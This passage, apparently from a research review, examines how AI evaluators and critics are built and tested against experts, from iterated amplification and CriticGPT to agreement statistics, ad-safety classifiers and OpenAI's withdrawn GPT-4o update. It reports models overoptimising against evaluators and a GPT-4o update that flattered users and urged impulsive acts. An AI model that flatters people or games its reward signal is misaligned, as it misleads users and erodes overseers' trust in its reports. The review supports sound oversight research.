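A developer could instead try to improve the judgement before training a system to reproduce it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose *iterated amplification*, in which a person answers hard questions with help from several copies of the system being trained. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, the person might ask the copies about costs, likely usage and risks, and then weigh their answers. The system learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies better able to help the person with harder questions.

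To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate the person's part in this. Four processes run in parallel:

1. The person answers sampled questions with the assistant's help, and the developer records every subquestion and final answer.
2. A *human predictor* trains on these records to choose subquestions and combine answers as the person would.
3. The predictor and the assistant together answer many more questions.
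4. The assistant trains on those answers.

At first the assistant answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once the assistant has learned to answer those, the person can use it to help answer slightly harder ones, and so on.

One of the five test tasks amounts to finding where a card in a 64-card deck ends up after the same shuffle is repeated up to 63 times. The system can look up the effect of only one shuffle, so to find the card's position after 40 shuffles, it finds the position after 20 and then where a card starting there would be after 20 more. The assistant masters two or three shuffles first, then four to seven, and reaches 32 to 63 at the fifth level.

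Learning such tasks from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed only 7,000 examples of how to split up questions for the shuffling task, and the number ranged from 6,000 to 24,000 across the five tasks. At $50 each, 7,000 examples would cost $350,000 and ten million correct answers would cost $500 million. With amplification, the assistant learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question.

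However, a hand-written program took the place of the person, and it could always split up a question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can do this for realistic tasks. The experiments do show that training can remain stable even though the assistant is learning from answers it helped to produce.

Errors could still build up. If each round independently kept 98% of the fidelity of the round before, ten rounds would keep $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. To keep 95% over ten rounds, each round would have to keep about 99.5%.

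Fidelity falls faster when one answer depends on several others. In the shuffling task, each level needs two correct answers from the level below. If the system also made a new error of its own 2% of the time at every level, and nothing corrected the errors, accuracy at level $n$ would be

$$0.98^{\,2^n-1},$$

which is 98% at the first level, 87% at the third and 53% at the fifth. In the experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next.

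Comparing answers can recover some of the loss. In a shortest-path task, the hand-written program compared two possible first steps and kept the one that seemed closer to the goal. This helps with random errors, but not with a mistake that every copy of the assistant shares.

### Showing judges possible faults

A simpler way to help the judge is to list possible faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise summaries by imitating human critiques. To test whether its critiques made people more accurate, they had writers hide a flaw in a summary and record it. Labellers who saw eight of the model's critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labellers without help. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points.

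Across all the summaries, labellers with help made about 50% more criticisms and took only slightly longer. For the summaries with hidden flaws, the writers considered 71% of these labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for labellers without help. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. These figures imply that invalid ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code at OpenAI. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, then ranked several critiques of each program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could reward critiques for finding it, not just for sounding convincing. These rankings were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. In automated tests, critics trained without planted bugs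 did much worse.

CriticGPT found substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. For code with ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than those who worked alone. They also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

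The researchers then ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training examples that one person had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a reviewer read its critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The critic probably found real problems, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged. Some reviewers may also have agreed with persuasive but mistaken critiques, since these answers had no planted bugs to check the critiques against.

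Neither study trained a worker on the assisted judgements to see whether it improved. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive and warned that critics might remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

### Written feedback on stories and research plans

If an expert's written criticism can help another judge, it may also help train an evaluator. Ye and Benton tested this on their short-story and research-plan tasks, which have no answer key. Claude Opus 4.1 judged Qwen3-8B's stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for alignment experiments. The evaluator started as a copy of the model being judged. In the more successful version of the method, it then trained on the judge's critiques and scores, with a new batch of them every few hundred training steps.

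Training a worker directly on the judge's scores raised the average by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The researchers measured each cheaper method by the share of this gain that it achieved:

| Evaluator | Stories: share of gain | Fewer judgements by a factor of | Plans: share of gain | Fewer judgements by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given only the judge's instructions | 8% | – | 39% | – |
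| Given a rubric or examples based on feedback | up to 35% | 50 | up to 35% | 30 |
| Trained on a smaller set of critiques | about 80% | up to 20 | 100% | 10 |
| Trained on a larger set of critiques | 100% | 3 | – | – |

For stories, an evaluator trained only on scores was much easier to exploit, and overoptimisation began within 200 steps in every round. One trained only on the written feedback did as well as one trained on both. But writing a critique takes an expert longer than giving a score, so the saving in expert time is smaller than the factors in the table. A twentyfold reduction would still leave roughly 7,500 critiques of stories, which would take 6,250 hours at 50 minutes each, the typical time for the code reviewers.

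The study uses the judge's own score as ground truth, so exploiting the judge's quirks would count as success, as in Asghari and colleagues' experiment. It therefore measures how many judgements a developer needs from a competent judge, and does not test what happens when the judge is mistaken.

### Critics weaker than the worker

A critic who can't solve a problem may still notice that an answer ignores one of the conditions. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small language model criticise a larger one, which then revised its answer. With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions.

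Much of the second gain may have come from having another attempt. With 16 attempts at each instruction task, the larger model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks without critiques and 90.8% with them. When the researchers reused a critique that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where they could find one, the figure was still 88.0%. They did not test revision without any critique, which Saunders and colleagues had found to be a strong alternative.

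Jin and colleagues then trained larger models to give better answers without a critic's help. In each round, the larger model wrote eight answers to every question, the critic commented on them, and the model revised them. The researchers kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. They then trained the model, without showing it the critique, to assign each next word the same probability as it did when it could see the critique. For example, if the word "unless" had a 10% chance without the critique and a 40% chance with it, training would push the 10% towards 40%.

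On the instruction test, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions held back from training, Qwen3-4B improved from 38.2% to 42.7% midway through training, then fell to 39.3% by the end. A developer would need a trusted way to check answers to know when to stop training.

The method also needs correct answers during training to decide which critiques to keep, and nobody has those for a task that no judge can assess. If misled judges chose the critiques instead, they would keep ones that led to convincing wrong answers. The result is therefore evidence that a weak critic can suggest useful revisions, but not that it can replace a reliable judge.

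### Confidence without accuracy

Assistance might make judges more confident without making them more accurate. Developers who train a critic on people's rankings reward it for critiques that people like, and so for being persuasive as well as correct. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, readers who saw the trained worker's arguments more often accepted a wrong answer with 100% confidence. This is only rough evidence, because the payment scheme discouraged people from saying they were unsure, and the arguments came from the worker itself rather than a critic.

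The hidden-flaw experiment is better evidence that assistance can improve accuracy, because greater confidence alone would not help a labeller find a particular flaw. But judges who see a list of possible flaws may also reject more good outputs. The main tests of CriticGPT used programs with known bugs, so they do not measure how often reviewers would wrongly reject correct code.

Suppose a critic's assistance raises the share of bad outputs that a judge catches from 27% to 45%, but raises the share of good outputs the judge rejects from 10% to 20%. If half of the outputs are bad, the judge's accuracy rises from 58.5% to 62.5%. If only a tenth are bad, it falls from 83.7% to 76.5%. The same critic could therefore improve accuracy early in training but reduce it later, when the worker produces fewer bad outputs.

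To test the objection directly, researchers would need to have people judge a realistic mix of good and bad outputs, with and without assistance, and compare their verdicts and confidence with a better-informed source of truth. They would then train one worker on each set of verdicts and check the workers' outputs against the same source.

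## Comparisons of automated evaluators with expert panels

The most direct way to test an evaluator is to compare it with an expert panel on a gold set. Several teams have done this in medicine, journalism, business and customer service. Their results depend heavily on how they measured agreement.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each flag 5% of legal memos as unfit to send, choosing them at random. Both leave a memo unflagged 90.25% of the time and both flag it 0.25% of the time, so they agree on 90.5% of memos without having read any. *Cohen's kappa* removes the agreement that chance would produce:

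$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same flagging rate but flagged at random. In the example both are 0.905, so kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give 1.

In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026), pairs of physicians judged whether a chatbot's answers met 911 medical criteria. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, but kappa was only 0.51 because they would have agreed on about half by chance.

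Kappa also depends on the proportion of bad outputs. An evaluator that correctly classifies 90% of good memos and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.8 if half the memos are bad, but 0.43 if only 5% are. A developer therefore needs to know that proportion in each of two gold sets before comparing their kappas.

*Krippendorff's alpha* makes a similar correction by looking at disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

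where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same case, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole collection. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skip cases, and it can treat near misses as less serious. One common version squares the gap between scores, so 5 against 4 counts as 1 and 5 against 1 counts as 16.

Alpha falls below zero when raters disagree more than chance would predict. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B rated the toxicity of chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Its alpha with human ratings was −0.54, partly because it used the scale the wrong way round. Reversing its scores raised alpha to 0.39.

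Many studies report *F1* instead. For a label such as "unfit to send", precision is the share of the evaluator's flags that are correct, recall is the share of unfit memos that it flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In the random example, F1 is 0.05 for the "unfit" label and 0.95 for the other. Their plain average, *macro-F1*, is 0.5. An average weighted by the number of cases is 0.905, which hides the failure as raw agreement does. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses macro-F1 to avoid this problem.

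### Experts as the yardstick

An evaluator can't agree with two experts who contradict each other, so researchers usually compare its agreement with experts to the experts' agreement among themselves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) did this for professional work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts compared unlabelled work from AI models and human professionals. Each comparison took over an hour, and with nine per task, evaluating one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time.

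To reduce this cost, the team trained an experimental evaluator to make the same comparisons. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If guessing would give 50% agreement, the evaluator's margin over chance was about three quarters of the experts' margin (16 points compared with 21).

An evaluator could also agree with experts more than 71% of the time. Suppose each comparison has a verdict that most experts would give, and each expert independently gives it 82% of the time. Two experts would then agree about 71% of the time, but an evaluator that always gave the majority verdict would agree with any one expert 82% of the time. An evaluator that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is therefore about as good as one more expert, and could still improve. On the same assumptions, Patwardhan and colleagues' evaluator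 gives the majority verdict about 75% of the time. They do not consider it a full substitute for experts and still recommend human comparison.

Agreement between experts shows only that they apply the same standard. They may all miss the same errors, as the lawyers who never looked up citations did.

### Building a gold set

Goldfarb and colleagues describe in detail how they built the gold sets for their evaluators of news answers:

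1. Senior experts assess real AI outputs in interviews. The interviewers ask which details the experts noticed and what would have changed their judgement.
2. A small team turns the recurring reasoning into written standards. Each standard has a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons.
3. Two experts who did not write the standards label the same cases independently. If alpha is below 0.67, senior experts look for the cause and the team revises the standards.
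4. A senior expert settles the remaining disagreements. Where reasonable experts differ deeply, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary.
5. The developers build the simplest evaluator that can do the task, using a language model only for steps that need judgement and ordinary code for the rest.
6. They run it on the gold set, work on the standard with the lowest agreement, and test again. A person reviews every iteration.

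Developers stop refining an evaluator when its agreement with the experts no longer improves, or when it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. The second condition may end the work too early, since an evaluator can agree with the experts more than they agree with each other.

The final results come from separate test sets of roughly 100 to 160 cases:

| Label | Alpha between two experts | Evaluator's weighted F1 | Evaluator's macro-F1 |
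|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source (six categories) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Neutral answer | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Political lean (three categories) | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The paper's main results are weighted F1 scores, and its target is a score above 0.70. When a label is rare, an evaluator that flags at random could meet that target. The macro-F1 scores are also above 0.70, so the evaluators learned to recognise the rarer labels.

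Alpha and F1 are on different scales, so the table doesn't show whether the evaluator matched the experts. For neutrality, the evaluator was right on 86% of cases and about 60% of the answers were not neutral, which roughly converts to a kappa of about 0.7, close to the experts' alpha of 0.72. But the evaluator had an easier target, because a senior expert had already settled the disagreements.

The evaluator agreed with the experts much less on whole answers than on individual sources. The rank correlation was 0.76 for individual sources, but only 0.37 for the average quality of the sources in an answer. One possible reason is that averages vary less than individual scores, so small errors change the ranking more easily. A developer who used this evaluator to train a worker would be rewarding whole answers, where the evaluator is less reliable.

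Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their evaluator with two that coding agents had built from a short task description. On detecting bad sources, kappa was 0.79 for the expert-based evaluator and 0.03 and 0.30 for the agent-built evaluators. The agents had no access to the written standards or the labels and made only one round of revisions. The comparison therefore shows that expert input helped, but not whether the labels added anything once the standards existed. Goldfarb and colleagues' own organisation, Forum AI, developed the method they were testing.

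### Tuning on the same cases

Testing many versions of an evaluator on one gold set makes the best-scoring version look better than it is. Suppose 20 versions all truly agree with experts on 80% of cases. On a gold set of 230 cases, chance will typically move each version's measured agreement up or down by 2.6 points, and the best of the 20 will score about five points too high. With 100 cases, it will score about 7.5 points too high.

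Successive versions of one evaluator tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this effect. But developers also add instructions to fix particular cases in the gold set, and those instructions may not help on other cases. Goldfarb and colleagues' held-out test sets guard against both problems, as long as nobody uses the test results to choose the next version.

Janusko and colleagues adapted small language models to 9,615 human-rated chatbot answers, starting the training in two different ways. Their main comparison uses whichever start scored better on the test set, which made the test set part of the tuning. Choosing the better of two equally good versions raises the score by a little over half a standard deviation on average. Judging by how much alpha varied between repeated runs, this raised alpha by less than 0.01 for their most stable model and by up to about 0.05 for the least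 stable. Many of the improvements they report are far larger.

Moving to new material made a bigger difference. After training, Llama 3.1 8B's alpha for toxicity was about 0.75 on new answers from the same collection of shop chatbot conversations. It was 0.41 on ToxiGen, a set of isolated texts with its own human ratings, a drop that a held-out set from the original collection could not have revealed.

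### Criteria written by physicians

Mahmoud and colleagues checked their workers with HealthBench, a medical test that Arora and colleagues released in 2025. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, and a language model grades answers against it. The score is the points earned, minus any points lost for harmful content, divided by the maximum positive points. If an answer earns 5 points for advising emergency care, misses 3 by not asking about medication and loses 4 for suggesting a dangerous drug, it scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

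A rubric leaves the evaluator with smaller decisions, but they still need checking. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, reports that HealthBench's data for this check contain 29,511 model responses with about two physician grades each. The data cover only 34 general criteria that apply across many conversations, while 85% of the criteria used in the paper were specific to one conversation. An evaluator that agrees with physicians on the general criteria may not agree with them on the specific ones.

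The physicians also have to anticipate the errors an answer might contain. If an answer invents a drug interaction that no criterion mentions, it loses no points for it. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests for this by planting errors in answers and grading the versions with and without them. The two versions get the same score unless the grader changes its verdict on at least one criterion.

Criteria can also be unsuitable for the place where they are used. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine, changing emergency numbers, drug names and clinical guidelines, and compared the result with a plain translation. The two versions ranked 18 language models in a similar order, but verdicts differed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% from rerunning the grader.

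On well-defined criteria, automated evaluators can match individual physicians. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the automated grader agreed with the majority verdict of three physicians at a kappa of 0.86. Individual physicians averaged 0.81 against a similar reference based on their colleagues' verdicts. The grader also scored higher than the physicians in judging how a model had used evidence, but according to the paper, this should not be treated as an advantage, because the physicians' verdicts there were ambiguous.

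Changing the grader can shift every model's score. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, compared GPT-5.1 as a grader with one that its developers had aligned with physicians. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for each of the 11 models tested.

### Executive decisions

Business advice has no answer key, and experts disagree about it more. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 tasks based on real European business cases. Six language models answered each task, and two experts graded each answer. The grading took more than 4,000 hours in total. The experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as reasoning, marked it against a checklist, and ranked the six answers to each task. DeepSeek v4-Pro, the automated evaluator, did the same. Arnal and colleagues chose a model outside the six because earlier research had found that language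 models favour their own writing.

*Kendall's tau* measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For rankings based on the 1-to-5 scores, tau was 0.35 between two experts and 0.48 between the evaluator and an individual expert. If there were no ties, two experts would have ordered about two thirds of pairs the same way, and the evaluator and an expert about three quarters.

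However, the evaluator's scores were more spread out than the experts'. Experts gave the best model an average of 4.14 and the worst 3.04, while the evaluator gave them 4.54 and 2.72. On the checklists, the evaluator was stricter than the experts with every model, especially the weakest. This difference can change which models pass when a developer applies a pass mark. One of the study's conditions for solving a task is an average score of at least 3, and the weakest model's overall average was above 3 when experts scored it but below 3 when the evaluator did.

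Arnal and colleagues think the wide spread produced the stronger correlation, but tau depends only on order, so stretching all the scores would not change it. The evaluator may instead have followed the experts' shared standard without the quirks of any one expert, as in the GDPval example. Its tau with the experts' average score was even higher, at 0.54, which fits this explanation. If so, the evaluator could be useful for ranking models but would need recalibrating before anyone relied on the scores themselves.

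### Safety in customer service

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) found much larger gaps in 242 customer-service conversations with voice agents. In the telecom conversations, people gave the agents an average of 0.99 out of 1 for handling irreversible actions safely, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave about 0.2. The gap was similar for safety recall, a related measure. It was much smaller in the retail conversations, where people gave 0.69 and the two models gave 0.51 and 0.43.

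The paper suggests that the evaluators scored transfers to human staff inconsistently. When a customer's SIM card is locked, for instance, passing the call to a person is the safe choice, but the evaluators sometimes credited the agent for this and sometimes penalised it for not finishing the job. A written rule about transfers might remove some of the disagreement.

The evaluators were also far too generous in judging whether an agent achieved the customer's goal after mishearing something. In telecom, people scored this at 5%, GPT-4.1 at 27% and GPT-5 at 32%. The three human annotators also differed most on this measure, whereas all three gave high safety scores in telecom.

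These figures warrant some caution because one annotator's average for safety recall was 1.043, although recall can't exceed 1, and another annotator's retail scores were identical in all three versions of the experiment. The study also compares averages rather than verdicts on individual conversations. Two raters who each pass half the conversations have the same average even if they disagree on every one, so the close averages on some other measures, such as efficiency, do not prove agreement.

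### Known biases

To find out why an evaluator disagrees with experts, researchers can change one irrelevant feature at a time. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 evaluators for 12 biases with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench, which is built from pairs of answers that people had already compared. For seven of the biases, a language model rewrote the worse answer to add an attractive feature, such as extra length, a citation, polished formatting or a confident tone, and weakened that feature in the better answer. A second model removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. Other tests swapped the order of the answers, added a claim that most people preferred the worse one, or added a statement of the writer's gender or race to the better one.

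The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. It ranged from 10% to 42%. Length, order and formatting were among the most persistent problems, although researchers have known about them for years. Some verdicts also changed from wrong to correct, and subtracting these gives the net loss of accuracy:

| Evaluator | Accuracy before changes | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Net loss of accuracy |
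|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 2.1 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 1.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% | 14.2 points |
| Auto-J-13B | 65.6% | 38.5% | 21.0 points |

For the two most robust evaluators in the table, gains elsewhere offset most of the lost verdicts, so much of their 10% or 11% may be inconsistency rather than bias. The reward models in the second and third rows both have 83% accuracy, but one lost about nine times as much accuracy as the other. A developer choosing between them by their agreement on an ordinary gold set would have no reason to prefer the safer one. The evaluators all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

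Zhou and colleagues then trained evaluators on pairs in which the worse answer had the misleading feature. For a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong fell from 31% with ordinary training to 9%. But the retrained model was more accurate on the altered pairs (84%) than on the originals (77%). It may have learned to mark down features such as citations and polished formatting, because the superficial features in its training examples always appeared in the worse answer. A worker trained against it might learn to leave out citations that an expert would want.

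### From fixed cases to a trained worker

A bias that barely affects an evaluator's agreement with experts on a gold set can cause most of its errors once training begins. Suppose 1% of the memos in a gold set cite an invented case, and the evaluator wrongly passes all of them but agrees with experts on 95% of the rest. Its agreement is 94%. If the worker learns during training to invent a case in 40% of its memos, agreement falls to 57%, although the evaluator hasn't changed. GPT-4o mini became less reliable in a similar way in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

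None of these comparisons trained a worker against the evaluator and then asked the expert panel to judge the result. GDPval came closest, with an experiment in which GPT-5 wrote four versions of each piece of work and another copy of GPT-5 chose the best. Experts' preference for the results rose by five points, but Patwardhan and colleagues had also improved the prompt, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the selection. Choosing among four versions is also much weaker optimisation than in Gao and colleagues' simulations, which used thousands of responses per prompt.

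A developer could run a harder test without training anything. The worker would write 100 answers to each task, and the experts would judge only the evaluator's top-scoring answer and one chosen at random. For 200 tasks at $50 a verdict, this would cost $20,000. If the experts liked the top-scoring answers no better than the random ones, the evaluator would be unfit for training, however well it agreed with the gold set.

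## Evidence from evaluators in use

Evaluators in daily use are subject to real-world drift, sometimes for years. The companies that run them write most of the accounts, choose what to publish, and seldom test the old and new methods side by side.

### Google's unsafe advertisements

Google has to find advertisements that break its policies, such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of the ads in normal traffic. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how their team there decides which ads to send to experts:

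1. A language model reads a description of clickbait and labels a large pool of ads as clickbait or harmless.
2. Software groups similar ads, separately for each label. If a clickbait group overlaps with a harmless group, the model is probably confusing the two.
3. Within each overlap, the software finds ads that are close together but have different labels. If there are too many pairs for the experts, it gives priority to those that cover more of the pool.
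4. Experts label these pairs. The team randomly assigns some of the labelled cases to testing the model and the rest to retraining it.
5. The team repeats the process until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The team tried this with two small Gemini models on two tasks, one harder than the other. For comparison, it trained the same models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task. On the easier task, the experts labelled about 400 cases for training and 250 for testing. On the harder one, they labelled about 250 and 150. The table shows each model's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa:

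| Task | Model size (parameters) | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model did much better with the expert labels. The smaller one only matched its crowd-trained version, though with far fewer labels.

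These experiments reduced the number of training labels by a factor of about 250 on the easier task and 400 on the harder one. Krause and Chang say that Google's production systems, which use larger models, need up to 10,000 times less data. The title of their paper refers to this figure, but they publish no results for those systems.

Using fewer labels also does not necessarily cost less. Two experts rated each of the 400 training cases on the easier task, which would cost $40,000 at $50 a verdict. The 100,000 crowd labels would cost less than that at any price below 40 cents each.

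The experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from active learning, because several other things changed at the same time. The labels were better. Crowd workers agreed with the experts at a kappa of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so a model that copied the crowd perfectly would have scored no higher. The share of policy-breaking ads in the data also rose from about 5% to 40%, and training ran over several rounds. To isolate the effect of selection, the team would have needed to train another model on expert labels for randomly chosen ads. If clickbait makes up less than 1% of the pool, 400 random ads would contain fewer than four examples on average. A fairer comparison would therefore draw ads at random from both those the first model flagged and those it passed.

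The test cases came from the same kind of confusable pairs as the expert-labelled training cases, so the test probably favoured the models trained on those cases. It is also a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary traffic, where most ads are easy to classify.

### OpenAI's moderation classifier

An older project did compare choosing cases by classifier score with choosing them at random, using the same labelling process. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that OpenAI built to detect hateful, sexual, violent and other undesired text. For each round of labelling, the team scored a large random sample of production text, then picked some cases at random, some with a high score in any category, and some with a score closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

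Both versions of the classifier started with the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, the team scored 500,000 production samples and chose about 2,000 to label, using either the mixture of methods or random choice alone. About 40% of the samples chosen by the mixture contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. In each category, undesired text was 10 to 22 times as common in the mixture's samples. At the rates for self-harm, 2,000 labels would yield about 37 examples with the mixture and two with random choice. The classifier trained on the mixture's samples also improved more in every category than the one trained on random samples.

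Selection probably helped more here than in the preference experiments, where it often failed to beat random choice, because undesired text is rare. A random sample of text hardly ever contains a threat, whereas almost any two summaries make a usable comparison. The team did not test the three ways of picking cases separately, so the benefit may have come mainly from finding more undesired text rather than from labelling cases where the classifier was uncertain. They also ran each version only once.

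Undesired text is so rare that raw agreement is a poor check on the annotators. For each category, auditors therefore review 10 cases that annotators marked as undesired and 10 that the classifier rates as probably undesired. When annotators and auditors disagree, they discuss the cases in regular calibration sessions, and the team clarifies the written instructions.

To find wrong labels in the training data, Markov and colleagues split the data in two, train a model on each half and use it to score the other half. Auditors check a random sample of the cases where the model disagrees with the label. If more than 30% of those labels are wrong, annotators relabel all the cases of disagreement. This catches isolated slips, but not a mistake that annotators make throughout the data, because both models will learn it.

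### A copy of a copy

A more recent Google system adds a second stage of distillation. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for ads that are offensive only beside certain searches. An ad for a "Night Out Dress" is harmless by itself but inappropriate for someone searching for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. The full system handles about 100 billion pairs of searches and ads a day, so the final classifier must be very small and fast.

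The team trains a large Gemini model, the "teacher", on a limited set of pairs labelled by people. The teacher then labels billions of pairs for a small "student" model, which never trains on human labels directly. To find rare cases for training, the team starts with ads that people have labelled offensive and searches for others with similar images and landing pages.

To guard against drift, the team periodically retrains the student on fresh data, regularly has the teacher score a sample of live traffic to check the student's scores, and uses an alert that goes off if the student's average score changes significantly. The alert could miss a new kind of offensive ad that the student scored as harmless, because the average would stay the same. The teacher's scores might expose that mistake, but finding the teacher's own errors requires new human labels. The monitoring steps that Kumar and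 colleagues list do not include a regular human check of the teacher.

This study does have a control group, which used Google's previous classifier. Compared with that group, the new student reduced the number of offensive pairs shown in a live experiment by more than 80%, without wrongly blocking a larger share of harmless ones. But a third model, also based on Gemini, decided which pairs were offensive. The team gave it a different architecture from the teacher to reduce shared errors, and tested it against experts on difficult cases. When the model and the experts disagreed, a panel of policy experts sided with the model more often. Kumar and colleagues give no figures for this test. Eisenstein and colleagues found that closely related models can share blind spots. If these models do, the true reduction would be smaller than measured.

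### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to memory and newer data. Automated tests before the release generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

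OpenAI decided that the favourable results outweighed the testers' doubts. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test had a control group, but it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the update had trained the model to earn better votes. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in both training and the test. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, approval had similarly risen while correctness barely changed. The testers judged the model against OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Their check was more independent, although it produced only a vague impression.

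OpenAI states as fact that the update included the new feedback signal, that no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, and that the company launched despite the testers' doubts. It is less certain why the model changed. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. It believed that these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

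In a shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy with less hedging to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the feedback signal to test whether the votes were responsible.

OpenAI has since published stronger evidence about the cause of a milder fault. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. When researchers compared training outputs for the same task, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to those without in 76.2% of the datasets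 they examined.

The company applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. One likely reason is that developers reused some of the model's outputs as training examples. A developer who trains a worker on one evaluator's scores for legal memos should therefore also check the worker's emails and summaries, which the evaluator never scored.

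This account is also self-reported, and OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data together, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. But the comparison of outputs for the same task links the habit to a particular reward much more directly than anything published about GPT-4o.

### Standards that change during grading

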